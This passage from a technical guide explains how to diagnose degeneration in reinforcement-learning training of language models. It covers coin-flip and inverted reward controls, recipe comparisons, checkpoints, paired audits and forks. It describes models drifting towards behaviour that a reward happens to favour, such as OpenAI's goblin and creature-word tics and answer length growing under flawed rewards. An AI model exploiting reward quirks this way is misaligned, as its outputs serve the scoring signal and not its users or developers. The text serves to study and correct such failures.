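Repeating the run with other random seeds also helps to tell favoured drift from permitted drift. Favoured drift should usually go the same way each time, while permitted drift may appear in only one run or take a different form in each. Sullivan and Koller found signs of such variety. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds understood one another's reasoning less well than models from supervised training did. Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret, because a bias in the recipe or the starting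 model could push every run the same way.

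## What do control runs with swapped rewards and recipes show?

A control run repeats a failing run with one component changed. Singhal and colleagues kept the recipe and replaced their reward model with a formula that scores only length. Other controls keep the reward and change the recipe, as in the comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, or change the sampling software, as in the VeXact experiments.

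Swapping the reward also changes how the recipe operates. A stricter reward leaves more groups in which every response fails, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. A reward that moves the policy faster triggers clipping more often. The share of groups with equal scores, the share of clipped tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model are worth recording because they show whether the recipe operated the same way in two runs with identical settings.

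Researchers learned the value of recipe swaps before language models were trained with rewards. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues asked why PPO did better than its predecessor, TRPO, on simulated robot tasks. The usual PPO code also rescaled rewards, lowered the learning rate over time and included several other refinements unrelated to PPO's central idea. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without these refinements and found that the refinements explained most of PPO's lead.

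### Constant rewards

A null reward carries no information about the response. The simplest one gives every response the same score, so under GRPO every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this by giving every response a score of 0, which left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged. The loss had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so nothing else could change the weights.

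If the policy drifts under a constant reward, the cause must be another term in the loss, an optimiser setting such as weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at every step), or a bug. Fatemi and colleagues' GRPO run on unsolved problems was in effect such a control, since every answer scored zero, yet the model was soon writing very short answers. Their loss included a KL penalty, but if the reference policy was the starting model, the penalty's gradient was also zero at the first step and could not have started the drift. Rounding differences might have given the penalty a tiny gradient, which Adam's scaling can enlarge. Repeating the run without the penalty would test this.

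Constant rewards are more informative for PPO than for GRPO, because PPO's learned baseline can be wrong. In Fatemi and colleagues' PPO run, a constant score of −0.5 made answers longer, which they attributed to inaccurate predictions by the value function. With GRPO, a constant reward leaves the weights unchanged, so clipping never acts and entropy can't collapse. A GRPO run that shows no change therefore rules out very little.

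### Coin flips

A coin-flip reward scores each response 1 or 0 at random. Groups now contain different scores, so the advantages are non-zero and the weights move. But the advantage $\hat A$ is independent of the response, and its average is zero. Without clipping, the expected gradient is therefore zero as well:

$$\mathbb E\left[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\rho\right]=\mathbb E\big[\hat A\big]\,\mathbb E\left[\nabla_\theta\rho\right]=0$$

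Here $\rho$ is again the token's probability ratio. Any consistent change in the policy must come from parts of training that have an effect even when the score carries no information.

Shao and colleagues conclude that one part of the recipe, clipping, favours whatever the model was already likely to write, even when a coin flip decides the reward. With a limit of 20%, consider a token whose probability has risen by 25% since sampling. Clipping blocks the update if the response was rewarded, but the update still lowers the token's probability if it wasn't, so the average push is downwards. When a token's probability has fallen by 25%, clipping blocks the downward update instead, and the average push is upwards. Very likely tokens never reach the upper limit, so they only ever receive the upward push, while unlikely tokens soon reach it and are pushed back down.

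A single run with coin-flip rewards drifts at random even when the recipe has no bias, so drift must be consistent across repeated runs to suggest a bias. If final average length had a standard deviation of 80 tokens between runs, the mean of five runs would still have a standard error of 36 tokens, and an investigator could easily mistake luck for a small bias.

Coin-flip rewards also can't reveal the effect of length normalisation, because that effect depends on a relation between score and length. The table shows the earlier group of four answers, with 100, 300, 300 and 800 tokens, when coin flips choose the two winners under GRPO.

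| Winners of the coin flip | Pressure on mean length |
|---|---|
| Both 300-token answers | +0.43 |
| The 100-token and 800-token answers | −0.43 |
| The 100-token answer and one of 300 tokens (two ways) | −0.82 each |
| The 800-token answer and one of 300 tokens (two ways) | +0.82 each |

The six cases are equally likely and average to zero, so a coin-flip run could show no growth in length even though the same recipe lengthens answers under the real reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores has no consistent effect under coin flips either.

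The effect of length normalisation shows up if clipping removes more of the losing responses than of the winning ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues blamed this combination for the collapse in length under GSPO. A run with coin-flip scores would test their explanation directly, because answers should still get shorter if they are right.

A run with coin-flip rewards may also miss faults that appear only once the policy is far from its starting point or has lost much of its entropy. A real reward pushes the policy in the same direction for hundreds of steps, while coin flips mostly push it back and forth. It is therefore fairer to compare the two runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model than at equal numbers of steps.

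### Inverted rewards

An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. For a pass-or-fail reward, this reverses the sign of every GRPO advantage. At the first update, it also reverses the pressure from length normalisation (from +0.43 to −0.43 in the worked group) and any pressure from the reward itself. Effects that don't depend on the score, such as those of the KL penalty, keep their direction.

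If responses grow longer under all three rewards (normal, coin-flip and inverted), the cause is probably something independent of the score. If they grow under the normal reward and shrink under the inverted one, the growth depends on the score. The reward and length normalisation then both remain possible causes, and only changing the recipe can separate them. The comparison works best early in training, before the policies have diverged.

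In another control, Shao and colleagues selected problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that gave that answer. Only responses with an answer the checker can extract can earn this reward, so the model still learns the format. The researchers also suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, and that training therefore reinforces largely correct reasoning.

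### What coin flips did to Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using the same recipe with several different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
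| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

When rewards were random, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether each response had a 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward, although the speed of improvement varied. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 responses contains a rewarded response, so almost every prompt contributes nothing to training. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

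The change in style is more relevant to degeneration than the accuracy. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code. The coin-flip run raised this share to as much as 95.6%. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28%, so the pattern helped here. In another model, the same mechanism might strengthen a harmful pattern. OLMo2-7B-SFT, for example, wrote code in 98% of its responses and was right about half as often with code as without it.

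Qwen2.5-Math models also tended to repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models, and responses with code often avoided the problem. The researchers trained another set of models with a reward of 1 if no string occurred more than ten times in a response, and 0 otherwise. This raised the accuracy of both Qwen2.5-Math models tested and did little or nothing for the others. The coin-flip run may therefore have *reduced* repetition by encouraging code, though the study doesn't report repetition rates for that run.

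### Memorised problems and a poor starting prompt

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the accuracy gains to test problems in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

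To avoid memorised problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained on 700 of them at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with an accurate reward. When coin flips determined the reward, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed quickly with inverted rewards.

This shows that coin flips don't improve every task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. The experiment changed both the training problems and the test, and its accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses while the coin flip gave full credit or none. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two competition exams that Shao and colleagues used as further tests, offer a closer comparison. Coin flips added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers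 changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Each exam has only 30 questions, but the pattern is consistent with memorisation.

Part of the gain may also come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler before each question, the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as much as it rose after training with coin-flip rewards. Wu and colleagues think much of the apparent improvement comes from the model adapting to Qwen's chat template, which lowers the untrained model's scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that the template lowers these scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at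 least outperform the untrained model when the latter's prompt includes worked examples.

### Did clipping cause the changes?

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways: they deleted it from the loss, or limited each batch of rollouts to one update by either enlarging the update batch or sampling fewer rollouts. Averaged over several random seeds, none of these versions improved accuracy, while the clipped runs improved consistently. The model's average confidence in its tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

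Deleting clipping from the loss made training erratic, however, and some unclipped runs reached high accuracy by chance. The single-update runs were steadier, but they made one-eighth as many updates and so had less opportunity to drift. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but their abstract, revised in February 2026, now gives clipping as the explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with different algorithms, using coin flips as rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely than PPO and GRPO. Accuracy changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it under one random seed but lowered it under another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices and no language model, GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, while the basic policy-gradient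 method REINFORCE did not.

Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts in PPO and GRPO such as clipping and normalisation. Their comparison can't separate these, but the algebra helps. RLOO's baseline for each response is the average score of the others:

$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac1{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\left(r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\right)$$

The leave-one-out advantage, a sample's reward minus the mean reward of the other samples in its group, equals GRPO's numerator multiplied by a constant, which is 16/15 for a group of 16. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but the average advantage is still zero when coin flips determine the rewards. Clipping is therefore the more likely source of any consistent drift.

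Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with similar settings and got a different result for accuracy. Clipping lowered the policy's entropy, as expected, and entropy rose without it. But accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. They conclude that clipping makes the policy more predictable but does not explain the gains in accuracy.

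They support this with a calculation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and in their setting the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than the repeated runs, because with coin-flip rewards the unclipped part has a random sign. Its total effect therefore grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth as large could match the unclipped part's total effect after about 300 updates, and these runs last thousands.

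Chen and colleagues also explain how entropy can change without clipping. For a choice between two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the expected change in entropy from one small update has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.5$, $\Phi$ is 1 and entropy tends to fall, because a random push in either direction makes an even choice less even. At $\beta=0.95$, $\Phi$ is about −1.65 and entropy tends to rise. The switch happens at $\beta=0.824$. Random scores can therefore make an already confident policy less confident, and a coin-flip run without clipping may drift towards more random text.

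A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on coin-flip rewards without clipping, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. At around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. The same model also improved with coin-flip rewards and clipping, and the study reports no such failure in that run. Coin-flip rewards can't favour broken responses, so this is good evidence that the recipe alone can ruin a policy. The study doesn't describe the broken responses.

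### What the dispute leaves open

The cause of the accuracy gains is uncertain. Chen and colleagues argue against memorisation because the distilled Llama model improved while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the test problems, did not. Qwen's result suggests that memorisation isn't enough to produce a gain. But Llama's improvement doesn't show that a gain is possible without memorisation, since the researchers note that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500.

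The researchers propose instead that random scores harm stronger models less. If $n$ of 16 responses are correct, accurate scores would give those responses a total of $n(16-n)/16$ above the group average. The researchers call the amount that random scoring removes "damage", and its expected value is also $n(16-n)/16$. Random scores therefore remove the entire benefit on average, however strong the model is. The formula explains why the curves of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

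The evidence about predictability is firmer. Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that clipped updates concentrate the policy when a coin flip sets the reward, and a toy problem from Oertell and colleagues supports this. A loss of variety in a run with a real reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward is the cause until someone has run the same recipe with coin-flip rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines as routine controls. These experiments mainly tracked accuracy, entropy and the use of code, so anyone who runs the control to study degeneration should also measure length, repetition and format violations.

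### Crossing penalties with recipes

A crossed design tests every combination of reward and recipe, as in the two-by-two table introduced earlier. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA came close to this in *DLER*, where they tried to shorten a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to do this by designing better length penalties. The NVIDIA team kept the crudest penalty, which gives zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens, and changed the recipe.

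In one experiment, researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. Under GRPO, its answers got shorter but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. They then made three cumulative changes to the recipe.

The first change was to normalisation, with the trainer still subtracting the group's average score but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. Under GRPO, a lone success among 16 responses has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. With a common divisor, the lone success counts only 1.9 times as much. This may help because a tight length limit fails many sound but long answers, and the one that scores may have been short by luck. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points above GRPO's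 at a similar length, a difference of about one problem on the 30-problem test.

The next experiment raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. About 1% of tokens had been hitting the limits, and many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. With the higher limit, entropy no longer collapsed.

The last change was to discard prompts on which all 16 responses scored the same and draw replacements. At the start, nearly half of the prompts had no successful responses, and later about 40% had only successful ones. Without this filter, the average length in training settled near 2,000 tokens, well below the limit. With it, length fell at first and then rose again.

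Prompts on which every response succeeds teach the model nothing even without the filter, so the filter's main effect on learning is to put more useful prompts in each update. Liu, Dong and colleagues instead say that easy prompts had dominated the unfiltered batches and taught the model to be too brief. The changing mix of prompts may also distort the length curve, as it did in *NGRPO*. On AIME 2024, where the questions stayed the same, the full recipe gave shorter answers than the run with only the new normalisation.

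The final model did well. Accuracy in this table is the plain average over five mathematics benchmarks. Laser-DE is another group's released model, trained on the same dataset with a more elaborate penalty.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7,747 | 68.0% |
| Laser-DE | 3,209 | 67.9% |
| DLER | 2,405 | 69.7% |

### Does the recipe matter more than the penalty?

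Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried four length penalties with the new recipe: their truncation rule, a penalty that follows a cosine curve around the target length, and two from other groups, L1-Max and Laser. None gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the rest, and each only traded length against accuracy. The researchers conclude that the optimisation algorithm, not the design of the penalty, determines performance.

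That conclusion relies on comparing the effect of changing the recipe with the effect of changing the penalty, but the second effect may depend on the recipe. Only some of the combinations of recipe and penalty needed to check this have been tested.

| Length penalty | GRPO | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Trained | Trained |
| Cosine | Not reported | Trained |
| L1-Max | Not reported | Trained |
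| Laser | Other group's released models | Trained |

The right-hand column is good evidence that the choice among these penalties matters little once the recipe works well. To conclude that penalties matter little in general, we would need the same result in the left-hand column, but its one comparison suggests the opposite. Laser-DE cut the average length by 59% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Liu, Dong and colleagues note that studies of this kind commonly use GRPO. If Laser-DE did too, then a better penalty avoided most of the damage that truncation caused under the same algorithm. The loss of accuracy would then come from an interaction between a crude penalty and a fragile recipe, and fixing either one would help.

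The released models are imperfect substitutes for the missing runs. Other groups trained them with their own training times and settings, and some used different data. The released Laser models also use two later variants of the Laser penalty. The researchers don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

There is also no run without a length penalty under either recipe. Fatemi and colleagues shortened a similar 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 40% without a penalty, so the recipe and the choice of problems might account for some of the reduction here. Without such a run, we can't tell how much of the fall from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens came from the penalty and how much from the rest of training.

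The new recipe also needed adjustment for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, so the researchers raised the token limit to 6,000 and the upper clipping limit to 36%. The average response length fell by more than half, but accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers blame the drop on the public training data, and they recovered the lost accuracy by merging the trained weights with the original ones.

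The experiments show that the optimisation recipe can determine whether a given length penalty lowers accuracy. Someone who saw only the GRPO run would naturally have blamed the penalty for the drop in accuracy.

### Recipe changes that work only in some settings

*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested many popular changes to the recipe within one codebase and found that their value depends on the setting. Whether it was better to normalise over the whole batch or within the group depended on the scale of the rewards. Leaving out the standard deviation helped most on easy problems, where most responses to a prompt get the same score. The paper recommends subtracting the group's average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which is the normalisation Liu, Dong and colleagues chose.

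The result about reward scale is odd, because replacing scores of 0 and 1 with −1 and +1 leaves the advantages exactly the same under either kind of normalisation. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch. If such a change alters a run, the cause must be something outside the formula, such as another reward term whose relative weight has changed, or chance. Rescaling the reward is therefore a simple extra control. If it affects a trainer that normalises fully, the investigator should check the code and repeat the run with other seeds before attributing the effect to the recipe.

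*Tricks or Traps?* also found that a higher clipping limit helped models that had already learned to follow instructions more than it helped base models. A recipe change that fixed one group's model may therefore not fix another's, so the control has to use the same starting model, prompts and reward as the failing run.

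## What can intermediate checkpoints show that the final model cannot?

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The final model of a failed run may write long, repetitive answers with almost no variety, but its weights don't show which problem began first or what the reward favoured at the time. An investigator who has a series of checkpoints and the rollouts from the same period can often determine both without repeating the run.

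Comparing only the first and final models can also understate a change, because it misses any peak between them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted the word "wait" in answers from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a public model trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. The word's frequency on MATH-500 rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 by the last released checkpoint.

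### What to save and measure

Saved weights are enough to sample new answers, but not to restart training faithfully. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system that restores the model, the optimiser, the trainer and the rollout state, including the step counter and, where available, the random state and the position in the training data. Each resumed run also records its parent checkpoint, which keeps measurements from an abandoned branch separate from the history of the current one.

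Rollouts take much less storage than weights. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and Adam's two running averages add 56 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A thousand responses of 2,000 tokens each, with two probabilities per token, take about 24 megabytes. Researchers can therefore save rollouts at every step and weights less often.

The measurements below should use the same prompts and sampling settings at every checkpoint, apart from the reward, which also comes from the training rollouts.

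| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Reward | Each component separately, and its spread within groups |
| Held-out quality | A test or judge that plays no part in training |
| Length | Correct and wrong answers separately, with the share that hit the limit |
| Repetition | The average n-gram rate and the worst responses |
| Format violations | The share of failures under a checker separate from the reward |
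| Entropy | The average over tokens |
| KL divergence | The distance from the original starting model |
| Probability mismatch | The average and largest differences between sampler and trainer |

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why held-out quality and a fixed KL reference matter. It reports on a model trained in rounds, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint. The average internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds, but scores on outside tasks collapsed after the second. The final KL divergence in each round fell from 0.310 to 0.066 because it was measured from the previous round's model, not the original. Tang and colleagues also replaced their reference model every 400 steps, and KL in such a run can stay low while the policy moves far from where it started.

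### Which change came first?

To put events in order, an investigator needs to choose a rule for when each one begins before looking at the curves. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) dates a collapse to a given step if the reward falls below half its value at that step within the next 50 updates and stays there for at least 10 updates. For length or repetition, the onset could be the first checkpoint whose value falls outside the range that repeated sampling normally produces. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, changes 30 steps apart will look simultaneous.

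The order of onset can narrow the list of possible causes:

- A symptom present at step zero points to the starting model or the prompt template.
- A jump just after a change in the token limit or the training prompts points to that change.
- If the reward and the symptom rise together while held-out quality stalls, the reward is the natural place to look.
- Length that keeps growing after the reward has levelled off, as it did under GRPO in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, points more to the recipe.

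Entropy is harder to interpret. It rose sharply as the reward collapsed in all four settings that YSS and colleagues studied, but it can also fall in a failing run. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) argues that a fall after the reward has levelled off is fairly harmless, while an earlier fall is dangerous because the policy is losing variety when it still has much to learn. If entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length.

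Even when checkpoints show clearly which symptom appeared first, they do not prove what caused the failure. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GSPO, which was stable in their setup. They then changed the loss to give extra weight to tokens with a probability below 10%. The mismatch between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities rose before entropy or gradient size looked abnormal. Anyone who saw only this order would have blamed the software rather than the change to the loss.

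The distorted loss set off the growth in mismatch, since the stable run used the same software. Mismatch grew faster with larger distortions, and even a 20% increase in weight was enough to trigger the growth. Random weights that averaged 1 had no such effect, so the cause was the consistent bias, not added noise. But the software supplied the small initial mismatch that the recipe then enlarged.

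Some measures also change sooner than others. In the VeXact study, two KL estimates stayed nearly flat while the reward was already falling. An early signal is a good reason to test a component, but testing it still requires changing that component.

### Auditing pairs of rollouts

The paired audit checks whether, among rollouts to the same prompt, the reward gives higher scores to those with the symptom. The average difference is

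$$\Delta_{\text{audit}}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(\bar r_q^{\,\text{with}}-\bar r_q^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of prompts with at least one rollout of each kind, and the two terms are the average scores with and without the symptom.

Comparing answers within each prompt matters because hard prompts may produce both more symptoms and lower scores. Suppose an easy prompt gets one long answer that scores 1.0 and nine short ones that score 0.9, while a hard prompt gets nine long answers that score 0.3 and one short one that scores 0.2. Across all 20 answers, the long ones average 0.37 and the short ones 0.83. Yet the long answers score 0.1 higher on both prompts, so GRPO would reinforce them.

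The most useful rollouts usually come from checkpoints near the onset of the symptom. Earlier, few responses have the symptom, and later nearly all may have it, so there are few pairs to compare. The final model is therefore often a poor source for the audit.

If responses with the symptom score higher than those without it, the reward favours them, but possibly because of some other feature. Scoring versions rewritten without the symptom can show whether the symptom itself raises the score. If the two groups score about the same, the reward probably isn't favouring the symptom directly, and the optimisation recipe needs closer attention.

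### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The best public example of such an audit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, which explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. It found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, but a larger one with GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to investigate again.

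The investigators found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for playful language, which could also explain the difference, so these figures alone could not show that the reward was the cause.

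OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The audit is strong evidence that the reward favoured these responses, which would explain why they spread under the Nerdy prompt even if the recipe had no fault. It is weaker evidence that the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and rescoring the answer would test this. OpenAI does not report the size of the score difference or the number of datasets.

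The reward applied only to the Nerdy condition, yet a third of the "goblin" mentions came from outside it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mention rates during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, it would also have roughly tripled without it, from about 0.1% to 0.3%. OpenAI could have measured both rates in the final model, but needed measurements from earlier in training to see that they had risen together.

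Parallel growth suggests that the model learned a general habit from the Nerdy examples, which is plausible because the same weights produce every answer. But another reward that slightly favoured creature words could produce the same pattern. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out but doesn't give audit results for the others.

Reused data may have spread the habit of mentioning creatures further. Developers can reuse text from reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did.

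This fits OpenAI's account of data reuse but doesn't show how much the reuse contributed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly. Fine-tuning the same model with and without the creature examples would separate the two effects.

OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. Because it combined these repairs, we can't tell from later models how much each one helped. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking because OpenAI retired the personality, which changed the prompts and not the model's weights. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI reports no comparison of training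 recipes, so we don't know whether another recipe would have limited the spread.

### Longer answers to questions already solved

Length can spread between prompts in a similar way. During Ring-Zero's training, Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt. The answers kept getting longer, a pattern they call "length inertia", though the extra text could do little to improve accuracy on these questions.

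The reward may not have been training the model on some of the questions. If all 16 responses to a question are correct and well formatted, their advantages are zero, so any growth in the length of answers to that question must come from elsewhere, most likely from updates on other questions.

Tang and colleagues attribute the longer answers to their first-stage loss, which gives every token equal weight. They argue that the model learned to write more because longer answers were a safer way to collect reward. This explanation is incomplete because the reward scores whole responses, and the same loss also penalises every token of a long wrong answer. Their comparison of loss rules, described earlier, is better evidence that the optimisation recipe played a part.

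The tracked questions may also have changed during training. Tang and colleagues chose them by the model's success within a batch, so later batches could include harder questions that the model had only recently learned to solve. Following one fixed set of questions from an early checkpoint would avoid this problem. The token limit also affected length. A limit of 32,000 tokens produced answers nearly twice as long as a limit of 16,000, with only marginally higher reward.

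### Comparing updates on a frozen batch

A frozen batch shows how the recipe uses the scores that a paired audit examines. The investigator loads a checkpoint and its saved rollouts, then computes the next update under two rewards or two recipes. The text and starting weights are identical, so any difference between the updates comes from the change in reward or recipe.

The covariance calculation for length is a simple version of this test. The same calculation works for any other symptom if each response is scored 1 when it has the symptom and 0 when it doesn't.

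A more realistic version uses the network's own gradients. Take a response with the symptom, $y^+$, and a clean one, $y^-$, to the same prompt $x$, and define

$$h(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$$

A small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, changes this quantity by approximately

$$\Delta h\approx\nabla_\theta h\cdot\Delta\theta$$

If $\Delta h$ is positive, the update makes the response with the symptom more likely relative to the clean one. If its average over many pairs is positive under GRPO but negative under Dr. GRPO with the same reward, then the recipe determines whether the update favours the symptom, at least at this checkpoint. Testing every combination of two rewards and two recipes this way takes four updates instead of four training runs.

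The test should use the optimiser's actual step, including Adam's saved averages, because the raw gradient can point in a different direction. It should also cover every update the recipe makes on a batch, because clipping usually has no effect on the first update.

YSS and colleagues use a similar calculation for entropy, one token at a time. Their estimate of the change is

$$\widehat{\Delta H}=-\eta\rho A\left[p_s(\log p_s+H)-\sum_jp_j^2(\log p_j+H)\right]$$

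where $p_s$ is the probability of the sampled token, $p_j$ covers every possible token, $H$ is the entropy, $\rho$ is the probability ratio, $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ is the step size. With two tokens at 80% and 20%, and with $\eta$, $\rho$ and $A$ all equal to 1, reinforcing the likelier token gives −0.09 and reinforcing the other gives +0.35. A negative advantage reverses both signs.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with four updates per batch. In four combinations of model and dataset, the running total of this estimate followed the measured entropy before collapse, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. The estimate ignores how each token's update affects other contexts, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

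They then tested whether these updates caused the instability. Removing tokens with a large predicted increase in entropy kept all four runs stable for as long as they lasted. Removing tokens with a large predicted decrease as well made all four collapse earlier than the unmodified runs. Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapsed at about step 250 instead of about step 500. Training on fewer tokens therefore can't explain the first filter's benefit. The reward was the same within each comparison, so a change to the recipe was enough to prevent collapse.

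A frozen batch cannot show how an update will change future rollouts. It can also miss a small bias that becomes visible only after hundreds of steps.

### Forking a run

A fork lets the rollouts change. The investigator restarts from a checkpoint shortly before onset, changes one component in one branch and leaves the other branch alone. Both branches start with the same value of a measure $m$, so after $L$ steps the difference between their average slopes is

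$$\frac{m_{\text{changed}}(t+L)-m_{\text{unchanged}}(t+L)}{L}$$

Forks from a checkpoint save computation because they share the early part of training. Suppose a run fails at step 1,000, and the investigator wants to test four versions three times each. Twelve full runs would take 12,000 steps, while twelve 200-step forks from step 900 would take 2,400.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, swapped the reward partway through training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four rewards based on its own confidence. Under all four, its responses shortened from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With a reward based on test cases, responses still had about 5,300 tokens. The repetition rate rose from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0% under the confidence rewards, compared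 with 0.2% under the test-case reward.

The researchers then restarted training from saved checkpoints, using the test-case reward for 40 steps. The table shows the accuracy each restarted run reached on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark. Training with test cases from the start reached 15.4%.

| Reward before the fork | Fork at step 50 | Fork at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of predictions from uniform | 15.1% | 12.0% |
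| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Low entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that GRPO cannot recover the performance lost by late checkpoints. This holds for the first reward over these 40 steps, but the late forks from the other two nearly caught up with the early ones. In the late fork from the second reward, responses slowly began to lengthen again after the swap, which supports the old reward as the cause of the decline. Measuring their length only right after the fork would have made the new reward look ineffective.

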